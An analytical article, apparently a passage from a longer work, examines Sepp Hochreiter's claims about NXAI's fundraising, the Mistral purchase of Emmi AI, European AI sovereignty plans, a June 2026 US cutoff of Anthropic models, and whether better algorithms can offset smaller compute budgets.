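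The move from universities to companies is easier to document, partly because Hochreiter encourages it himself. He said he had taken some of his staff into NXAI to keep them and give them more computing capacity. A doctoral researcher who makes this move gives up some academic freedom but stays in Linz. This is a smaller loss for the university than a departure to Meta, and hardly a loss for the region.

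The term "brain drain" poorly describes the career of Johannes Brandstetter, a physicist who did his doctorate at CERN. Hochreiter encouraged him to go to Amsterdam, where Max Welling's group had taken up deep learning early, and he then worked there for Microsoft. According to Hannover Messe's *Companies are afraid of missing out* (2024), he later gave up that job for a professorship in Linz. He thus worked for an American company without leaving Europe, then moved from industry to a university, while the usual complaint is that researchers move the other way.

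Brandstetter admired Amsterdam because so many companies worked close to the university, which he had previously seen only in the United States. Over 100 companies were reportedly waiting for a laboratory on its campus. In Linz he wanted to do research for industry. Early in 2024, student numbers were at record levels, many German mechanical engineering companies were getting in touch, and the group had to turn projects down. This does not fit well with the idea that local industry ignores its university, although a firm may commission a project from a professor and still hesitate to hire his or her English-speaking graduates.

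In September, a month after the interview, Tips named the five firms behind the new industrial AI centre in Linz: voestalpine, Primetals, KEBA, Swietelsky and TGW Logistics. Their products include steel, control systems and warehouses, and Hochreiter thinks graduates find it hard to get jobs at firms like these. The centre will make that easier only if the firms also hire the people it trains.

### The search for €50 million

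NXAI was looking for €50 million in August 2026, half of what it had hoped to raise by the beginning of 2025. Hochreiter said it was hard to find investors in Europe. American investors told him the sum was far too small and that NXAI would have to seek 500 million. He said American money was available, "but then the company is in the USA".

A funding round ten times as large can give investors control of the company. Their share is the money they put in divided by the company's value after the investment. If investors thought NXAI was worth €200 million beforehand (an invented figure), €50 million would buy 20 per cent and €500 million would buy 71 per cent. The founders could accept the larger sum and keep control only if investors valued the company far more highly. Investors do that when they expect a company to win a very large market, which is harder to argue for a firm that sells forecasts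 to factories and warehouses than for one that promises a rival to ChatGPT.

Hochreiter also told Ertl that NXAI put 20 million into computing power straight away. The company's known funding comes to about €21 million, so either it had more money than the public record shows, or it spent nearly everything on computing power and had little left for salaries. If the second is true, NXAI's trouble keeping staff is partly the result of its early attempt to build a large language model.

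NXAI's other possible source of money is its customers. Hochreiter mentioned work with warehouses, where NXAI's model predicts how long goods take to produce and how they will sell, so that they do not spoil in storage. He said it could also predict delays on Austria's western railway line. But he added that clients' employees often resist because they fear losing recognition or their jobs to a better model from outside. This resistance slows sales, and investors cannot fix it. NXAI tries to bring these employees into the project.

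Hochreiter was confident in August that there would soon be a solution, but there has been no news of a completed funding round since then. The latest announcement, reported by Industriemagazin on 3 November, was NXAI's partnership with the German company NEURA Robotics. The two companies are developing a working memory for what a robot is doing now and an episodic memory for what it has experienced before. The partnership is a development agreement, and there is no sign that NEURA is also investing in NXAI.

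NEURA could probably afford to. In June it completed a funding round of up to $1.4 billion, the largest ever in Germany, according to *Robotics Company Sets New German VC Financing Record* (2026) by GTAI, Germany's trade and investment agency. The investors include the American companies Amazon, Nvidia and Qualcomm, as well as Bosch and the European Investment Bank. NEURA is still a German company, so Hochreiter's rule about American investors has at least one large exception. The rule may hold better for smaller start-ups, which have less bargaining power when a fund asks them to move their legal seat to a country whose law the fund knows.

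His broader statement, that there is no money in Europe, was wrong by the summer of 2026. SPRIND listed three European AI companies that had recently raised very large early rounds: AMI Labs in Paris with over $1 billion, Ineffable Intelligence in London with $1.1 billion and Recursive Superintelligence, also in London, with $650 million. Johannes Otterbach, who helped start the SPRIND competition, said these companies had disproved the idea that Europe could not raise billion-dollar rounds. He also said Europe needed thirty such companies and that Europeans should own the majority of them. So he shares part of Hochreiter's worry, but he is more concerned about who provides the money than about whether it exists.

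SPRIND is also distributing €125 million of public money without taking shares in return. Each of the ten teams gets up to €3 million, up to six will get another €8 million, and up to three will get a final €15.5 million, for a total of up to €26.5 million per winner. SPRIND will then help the winners raise €1 billion each. None of the ten teams comes from Austria, but some are working on AI for streams of measurements from machines, which is close to what NXAI does with TiRex.

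A narrower version of Hochreiter's claim is more believable. European investors now back a few companies with very large sums, and public agencies support very young ones. NXAI fits neither group. It is nearly three years old, has published its main technology, and wants a medium-sized sum to grow in a specialised market. Its failure to raise that money may reflect a gap in European finance, or investors may have looked at the company and not been convinced. Hochreiter's account is not enough to tell which explanation is right, and he has an obvious reason to prefer the first.

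### Pension funds and American venture capital

When Ertl asked why European money was so scarce, Hochreiter blamed people's mindset. He said savers would rather keep their money in savings accounts, and those who do invest choose the United States. He called it "crazy" that even local pension funds put money into American venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies, instead of financing European ones. He gave no figures for how much pension money goes to America.

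The way countries pay for pensions probably explains more than mentality does. Austria's state system is pay-as-you-go, so workers' contributions go directly to current pensioners. It covers most people's retirement and builds up no large pool of capital. Occupational pension funds exist but are small. American states and employers set money aside decades in advance, and in 1979 the US government clarified that private pension funds could put a small part of their assets into venture capital without breaching their duty to invest prudently. Pension money then became one of the main sources of venture capital. The Netherlands and Denmark also have large pension funds, so the divide is not simply between Europe and America.

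Fund size can also lead pension funds to choose American venture funds. A pension fund that wants to place €100 million with one venture fund, but provide no more than a tenth of that fund's money, needs a venture fund of at least €1 billion. Most funds of that size are American, so a manager may choose one without any prejudice against Europe. The manager also has a duty to future pensioners, and if American funds have earned more, investing at home would mean paying for industrial policy at those pensioners' expense.

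Hochreiter is right that Europe would have more start-up capital if more pension money went into European venture funds. But telling fund managers to change their attitude would achieve little in Austria, where they have little money to move. Larger European venture funds would help more, because the big pension funds of other countries could invest in them.

### The claim about Google

Hochreiter told Ertl that Google was building a team of 50 people to reproduce and improve what NXAI does. He said Google had enough staff and enough money for more computing power, and that NXAI was trying to hold its own.

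Nobody else has confirmed that this team exists, and Hochreiter did not say how he knew about it or which of NXAI's products it was copying. Google plausibly works on the same problems, since it has its own forecasting model, TimesFM, and has published designs that need less computation than the transformer. But a group could work on forecasting or efficient networks without reproducing NXAI's work. If the team is copying NXAI's work, that may well be lawful, because NXAI has published the method and code for xLSTM. Some of Hochreiter's former employees have gone to Google, but he did not claim that they had joined this team.

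### The sale of Emmi AI

Emmi AI is the success Hochreiter cited in the interview, and it complicates his argument more than anything else he discussed there. Brandstetter co-founded the company in Linz in 2024 as a spin-off from NXAI. Hochreiter says the whole team came from NXAI.

Emmi AI, like NXAI's AI4Simulation project, is trying to make engineering simulations faster. A conventional program calculates the physics in many small steps, which can take days, and it has to start again when the engineer changes a setting. Brandstetter trains a neural network on the results of many simulations so that it can predict the outcome of a new one within seconds. He argued in 2024 that this can work across different fields because a few processes, such as diffusion, occur in all of them. There is also plenty of simulation data to train on.

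In 2025 Emmi AI raised €15 million, by its own account the largest seed round (a start-up's first big investment) by an Austrian start-up. By 2026 it employed more than 30 researchers and engineers from eleven countries. These figures come from an Austrian economics ministry press release, APA-OTS's *Hattmannsdorfer und Pröll* (2026). A team from so many countries presumably works in English, which suggests that an employer in Linz can hire the graduates who Hochreiter says do not fit into local firms.

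On 19 May 2026 the French company Mistral AI, Europe's main developer of language models, announced that it was buying Emmi AI. Mistral explained in *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry* (2026) that it wanted its models to understand physics and use engineers' existing tools. The intended customers were aerospace, car and semiconductor manufacturers. Emmi's founders and staff were to join Mistral's science and applied AI teams.

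The price is uncertain. Mistral did not give one, and Tech.eu's *Mistral acquires Austria’s Emmi AI* (2026) called it undisclosed. The figure of €900 million comes from Ertl, who asked Hochreiter whether that amount had been paid in shares instead of cash. Hochreiter answered only that most of it was in shares, and neither confirmed nor corrected the figure. In May, French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI Buys Vienna's Emmi AI In +€300M Bid* had cited sources who said the deal was worth close to €300 million in cash and stock, but the article puts Emmi in the wrong city, so some caution is warranted. Insiders quoted in Invest in Austria's *Mistral AI acquires Austrian AI startup Emmi AI* (2026) spoke of hundreds of millions and one of the largest sales of an Austrian start-up.

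One possible reason for the gap is that the value of a payment in shares depends on the buyer's valuation. Landauro and Howcroft's *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round* reported on 8 September that Mistral had raised €3 billion at a valuation of around €21 billion. At that valuation, €900 million would be about 4.3 per cent of the company and €300 million about 1.4 per cent. The round came after the *Kurier* interview, but people close to the deal may already have expected a higher valuation. It is safest to say that Mistral paid several hundred million euros, mostly in its own shares.

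Payment in shares also explains how NXAI could share in such a sale and still be short of money. Hochreiter said that "we" had held a stake in Emmi AI and now held a corresponding stake in Mistral, but not how large it was or whether he meant NXAI, himself or both. Mistral is not publicly listed, and its chief financial officer, Johan Bergqvist, told Landauro and Howcroft that the timing of a listing was "still up in the air". Until it lists, the owners can sell their shares only privately, and NXAI cannot pay its researchers with them.

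Some of Emmi AI remains in Linz, which DORDA, a law firm that advised on the sale, describes as an official Mistral location. Verdict, a business news site, reported that Mistral would invest further in Austria, Germany and Lithuania, where Emmi's staff work. The jobs and expertise remain in Europe for now, and a graduate in Linz has one more well-funded employer nearby. But the headquarters is now in Paris, and a company can close or shrink a branch office more easily than its head office.

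Whether the sale supports Hochreiter's argument depends on whether it is judged for Austria or for Europe as a whole. Austria lost control of one of its most promising AI companies only two years after it was founded. Hochreiter said that Emmi had also struggled to find money, even though it had raised a record first round, which fits his view that European start-ups run out of capital as they grow. For Europe, the result is almost the opposite of what he warns about. A European company bought Emmi, so the technology stayed on the continent and the Austrian owners received a stake in Europe's most prominent AI firm. TNW's *Mistral buys Vienna’s Emmi AI to put physics into its industrial pitch* described the deal as the kind of consolidation within Europe that advocates of AI sovereignty had been asking for, but added that it did not prove their wider case.

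Mistral, too, is partly owned by non-European investors and has not moved away. The American investment firm PSG Equity and South Korea's Samsung led its September round together with the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund.

### The government's answer

Austria's government treated the sale as good news. On 22 July, eleven days before the *Kurier* interview appeared, the economics minister, Wolfgang Hattmannsdorfer, and the state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, visited Emmi AI. Hattmannsdorfer said that Mistral's decision to build on Austrian research clearly showed the quality of that research, and that future technologies should be developed in Austria, used in its industry and then taken to world markets. The sale meets the first aim, but Mistral will now decide how Emmi's products reach those markets.

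During the same visit, Brandstetter praised Austria's research, industry and skilled workers, but said it was crucial that technology companies could also find the finance they need in their growth phase. This is close to Hochreiter's complaint, and it came from a founder who had just sold his company. The ministry replied that two public agencies, FFG and aws, support companies from the first idea to international expansion. Its industrial strategy for 2035 is also meant to improve access to growth capital, though the ministry did not name a sum.

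Public support has since helped another Linz company, which has no large investor. On 15 September Ablatic AI, a JKU spin-off founded by Florian Zimmermann and Julian Mauerkirchner, released Talos-1, a language model for office tasks such as reading contracts and filling in forms. Its developers trained it on European supercomputers, with time provided by the EU's EuroHPC programme and AI Factory Austria, according to the company's press release, APA-OTS's *Talos-1 ist am Markt* (2026). They calculate from its design that it needs up to 14 times less computation than a conventional model of the same size. They report that it scored 74.4 per cent on Toolathlon, a test of tasks in real software such as email and spreadsheets, compared with 80.6 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and 74.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

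Ablatic chose the benchmarks itself, and a high score on one of them does not mean Talos-1 is as capable as those models overall. Still, two founders stayed in Linz and used shared public computers to build a product that more than 100 companies tried. Hochreiter had asked for a much larger budget for a similar purpose, and Ablatic's experience suggests that access to shared machines can be more useful than it seemed in 2023. But Ablatic still needs more servers before it will let customers sign up for the model themselves.

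## 2025 and 2026: dependence on American and Chinese models, and other European plans

Most Europeans who use a language model use an American one, so Talos-1 is an exception. Hochreiter described what he sees as the harms of this dependence in the August 2026 interview with the Austrian magazine *trend*. He told Judex that nearly all the common fears about AI are unfounded, including the fear that it will take people's jobs or wipe out humanity. He counted monopoly and the manipulation of voters among the few real dangers.

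### A monopoly on knowledge

Hochreiter said that all the large language models are American- or Chinese-owned, and he found it even more troubling that their owners now decide how knowledge is passed on. In his view, a chatbot gives information from an American standpoint, including American morals and culture, because it learned from internet texts written by Americans. He thinks any European culture left out of these systems will be lost.

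"All" goes too far, because Mistral is European, and earlier that month Hochreiter had said that "we" now held shares in it. His explanation is also incomplete, because training on text is only the first stage. Anthropic's chief science officer explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that companies teach a model how to behave in a second stage, called reinforcement learning. A company's values can enter at that stage too, and more European books in the training data would not remove them.

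When Judex asked where politicians could step in, Hochreiter answered that Europe was too late. He said nobody can tell American firms which training data to use. His only suggestion was to preserve European culture carefully so that people can later check "what was really in the books". National libraries already do much of this work. An archive helps readers catch false quotations and distorted summaries, but it is less useful against omissions because readers would have to know what was missing.

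Europe has slightly more influence than this answer suggests. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training material. The law cannot force them to add Austrian novels, but they must meet this requirement to sell in Europe. Hochreiter thinks little of the Act. While it was at an early stage, he exchanged many emails with members of the European Parliament, who he says had no idea what AI was. He also complains that the Act's definition of AI would cover the sine function, though he concedes that AI is hard to define. The complaint is exaggerated, because the definition requires a system to infer how to produce its output.

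### The cutoff of June 2026

On 12 June, two months before the interview, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer, including those in Europe, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter containing the order.

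The letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, and argued that the flaws found using this method were minor and that other public models could also find them. On 30 June the government lifted the controls. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security problems on its own initiative, tell the government about malicious use and work on standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

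The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models stayed available. American customers also lost access, so the order did not target Europe in particular. But it restricted access by nationality, took effect within hours, and ended through an agreement between the US government and one company. A European hospital or ministry that had built its work on Fable 5 could only wait for access to return.

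In Germany, the interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said that a country that did not help shape the technology could "very quickly end up among the victims". *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) also reported that the German research centre DFKI and its French partner Inria were about to sign an agreement for a joint AI centre. Bernhard Rohleder, who heads the German digital industry association Bitkom, defined sovereignty as having substantial abilities of one's own in key technologies and a free choice of where to buy the rest. He counted German models for machine data among those abilities, which would include work like NXAI's. However, a free choice of supplier is worth less if the best suppliers are all under the same government's authority.

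### DeepSeek and the industrial phase

In early 2025, Hochreiter explained why he did not expect Linz to produce a leading language model. The Chinese start-up DeepSeek had just presented a powerful model, reportedly built for a fraction of what its American competitors had spent. Hochreiter told STOL that DeepSeek had invested a great deal beforehand to arrive at a cheap model. "We would have had the technology, but never the team" or the computing resources to devise and test such a model, he said.

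DeepSeek's model was a transformer, so Hochreiter presumably meant general expertise rather than xLSTM. Nobody can check whether Linz had that expertise. The second half of his remark is more informative, because he concedes there that the low price of the final training run left out most of the cost.

He concluded that Europe should compete elsewhere, because AI was moving from scaling up to industrial use, the second and third of his three phases. Small models that specialise in one task can do well there, and they "don't have to know everything about Goethe" or the Renaissance. He expected many openings for Europeans once companies used AI in production and logistics. In the Erlangen lecture of August 2026, which Maier announced, he extended the third phase to robots.

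Hochreiter's remark about Goethe is in tension with his later worry about culture. A model that forecasts bearing wear does not need German literature in its training data, but it also does not help keep that literature in the systems that people ask about books. His industrial strategy could make European factories more independent without weakening the monopoly he described to Judex.

His phases also overlap more than the scheme suggests. Companies kept scaling after industrial use began. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest $650 billion in data centres in 2026, according to DW's *AI* (2026). They may be overspending, but they evidently do not consider the scaling phase finished.

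Others share Hochreiter's preference for specialised AI. The economist Philippe Aghion, who won a Nobel Prize in 2025, told DW that Europe may be unable to catch up in language models and should use its strengths, such as its health data. Like Hochreiter, he wants more venture capital and larger pension funds. In October, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) judged in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* that Europe's best chances of catching up lay in specific applications.

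### Five other plans

Several other Europeans think the continent needs larger models or institutions. The most expensive proposal comes from Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the inventors of the transformer. *KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026) reported in June that he wants to build a European AI with a team and estimates the cost at €50 billion. That is a thousand times what Hochreiter was seeking for NXAI the same summer.

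University of Würzburg's *Tailwind for AI Development in Germany and Europe* (2025) describes SOOFI (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models), a German project. SPRIND, the German innovation agency, set out its own programme in *Leapfrogging our way to European sovereignty in AI* (2025). Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, who lead the research confederation CAIRNE, want a single European centre, according to CESAER's *Europe needs a pan-European research centre for artificial intelligence* (2026). Christian Cyron and Jenia Jitsev, who work at the German public research centres Hereon and Jülich, argue for open frontier models, which are leading-edge general-purpose models that anyone can study and adapt.

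| Plan | Sponsor | Aim | Cost | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uszkoreit's European AI | Uszkoreit and a team | A European AI, with data centres that are available quickly | €50 billion | Proposal of June 2026 |
| SOOFI | German economics ministry; six research institutions and two start-ups | An open language model with 100 billion parameters, and a reasoning model based on it | €20 million | Under way by November 2025, with funding until the end of July 2026 |
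| Next Frontier AI | SPRIND | At least three European laboratories that develop new kinds of models | €125 million, then €1 billion for each winner from investors | Ten teams since July 2026; up to three winners in autumn 2028 |
| Single research centre | Hoos and Irgens | A "CERN for AI" under a treaty and public control | No figure | Proposal of February 2026 |
| Open frontier models | Cyron and Jitsev | The ability to build such models in Europe | No figure | An appeal without a project |

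SPRIND's position is closest to Hochreiter's. It wants to stay out of the current language model race and "leapfrog" to whatever comes next, including more efficient ways of training. But it also wants companies that can each absorb €1 billion, and it warns that Europe will become more dependent unless it trains its own models.

SOOFI's partners share Hochreiter's interest in industry but disagree with him about how to serve it. They want to build a large general model first and specialise it afterwards, because no European model is big enough to serve as a starting point. Hochreiter's small models do not start from a large general model. His approach suits forecasts from sensor data, but it is less convincing for tasks such as combining technical documents with regulations, which SOOFI's partners expect reasoning models to handle.

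SOOFI's budget of €20 million is small for its goal. If the partners trained all 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, with Nvidia H100 chips running at 40 per cent of their rated speed, the run would take about four million chip-hours and cost roughly €8 million at €2 an hour. The budget would cover one such run and some of the salaries, but leave little to correct mistakes.

Hoos and Irgens agree with Hochreiter that scattered computing power is not enough. They want to bring researchers, machines and long-term public money together in one centre founded by treaty. This is close to what the ELLIS letter requested in 2018, although Hoos and Irgens come from the rival group, CLAIRE. Neither group has persuaded governments to build such a centre.

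*Why we in Germany and Europe need to build our own open frontier models*, by Cyron and Jitsev, is the most direct challenge to Hochreiter's industrial strategy. They write that specialised models for narrow tasks are "not enough", and give four reasons. First, Europe can download many good models today, but their publishers or politicians can withhold the next generation, and there is no evidence that anyone can adapt an older model to match a newer one. Second, people can learn little from a model's finished parameters about how it will behave, so a proper safety assessment requires people who have built such models. Third, those who build at the frontier see new uses first and can keep them to themselves. Fourth, public researchers cannot study how frontier models are developed if the whole process is secret.

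The June cutoff lends some support to the first reason. The second and fourth justify a public research programme, but it might need only a few large open models rather than a European champion that matches every American release. Cyron and Jitsev also work for the kind of institution that would receive the money, just as Hochreiter owns part of a company that sells the alternative.

The dispute depends on whether general models will take over industrial work. If a future general model can plan a warehouse or control a robot better than a specialised one, and is cheap enough, Europe's industrial niche will shrink and its factories will also come to depend on American and Chinese models. Limits on memory, energy and response time protect the niche for now, and Hochreiter is betting that they will last.

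European leaders have been moving towards the more expensive options. In July the EU opened a call for seven AI "gigafactories", which are very large computing centres, as Euronews' *EU startet Ausschreibung für 7 KI-Gigafabriken* (2026) reported. In November Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said Europe needed €500 billion for purposes such as computing power and its own frontier models. She expects the money to come from private investors and the next long-term EU budget, according to trend's *EU braucht 500 Milliarden Euro für KI-Wettbewerb* (2026). Even this is less than the four American companies planned to spend in 2026. At the end of the month the EU's AI envoy gave Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *EU-KI-Gesandter* (2026), but the next long-term budget starts in 2028, which would be too late for that deadline.

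### Spending that flows back to American clouds

In *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) object that more European spending may not reduce dependence at all. The piece appeared in a series published with the AI Now Institute, an American research group that studies the power of technology companies. They distinguish between training a model, which happens once, and running it for users, which continues as long as people use it. European policy has concentrated on training, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google handle most of the daily work of running models.

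European cloud companies face a vicious circle. The most capable closed models run on American clouds, so European providers can offer only open ones. The largest open models need many expensive chips, which sit idle without customers, and customers stay away because the European selection is weaker. A model trained in a gigafactory may therefore run on an American cloud. If Europe builds its own capacity for running models, the leading American AI companies may be the only customers large enough to fill it.

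Kaltheuner and Saari use DeepL, a translation company in Cologne, as an example of the problem. DeepL trains its own models and used to advertise that it processed customers' data on its own servers. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would also use Amazon's cloud. Its multinational clients wanted the same fast service everywhere, and live voice translation requires data centres close to users.

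This is a serious problem for Uszkoreit's plan and for SOOFI, since both would produce large models that somebody has to run. It affects Hochreiter's approach less, because a forecasting model with 35 million parameters can run on a computer inside the factory, without a cloud provider. But DeepL also had its own technology and still needed Amazon to reach customers. If NXAI wants to sell forecasts to retailers around the world, it may face the same choice.

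None of these plans removes the dependence on American chips. NXAI trained its models on Nvidia hardware, and on 19 October the German government announced a partnership with Nvidia to bring more of the company's chips to Germany. Glauner and colleagues considered the deal sensible but no substitute for sovereignty in hardware and software.

### Whether better algorithms can replace money

Hochreiter's case for a small European competitor depends on the idea that a better algorithm can make up for a smaller budget. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Kaplan, who writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, less than outsiders had typically estimated. Elon Musk's xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, yet the result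 was not markedly better than smaller competitors, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, and some observers suspected that xAI lacked the others' improved methods.

But Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because companies use compute to find better algorithms as well as to train the final model. Researchers try many ideas, most of which fail, and testing each one takes chips. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic said on a podcast that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it pays for a large training run. Hochreiter had said the same about DeepSeek.

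Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple formula for the relationship, which he takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Under this formula, a laboratory with as many researchers as its rival but a hundredth of the compute advances at about an eighth of the rival's speed. To keep up, it would need about 43 times as many researchers. The exponents are assumptions, and one exceptional idea can make actual progress differ from any such average. Still, the formula shows why a shortage of chips slows even a group that works entirely on algorithms.

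Small experiments can also mislead. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements bring little or no benefit in small models but help in large ones. In his invented example, a method saves almost nothing in a small training run but makes a much larger one four times as efficient. A university group that could afford only the small run would probably drop the idea. Hochreiter's team has tested xLSTM's cost advantage in models of up to 7 billion parameters, so it is similarly uncertain how large the advantage would be in bigger models. By a common rule of thumb, training NXAI's largest language model took about 10^23 operations, a thousandth of Kaplan's upper figure.

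The gap in budgets is even larger. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The €20 million that NXAI put into computing power would cover about five hours of Anthropic's spending at that rate.

The benefit of a better algorithm also grows with its user's budget. If a new design halves the cost of training, NXAI can do €40 million worth of training for €20 million, but Anthropic can also do twice as much with its billions. The smaller company gains on its rivals only while they lack the method, and NXAI has published xLSTM. Patents could delay imitation, though a rival can often find another way to make a similar saving.

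Being outspent matters less where customers need only a model that is good enough. A warehouse manager deciding how much milk to order gains little from a model a thousand times larger. Once a small model forecasts accurately enough, further spending by Google brings the customer almost no benefit, and the cheaper supplier can win the sale.
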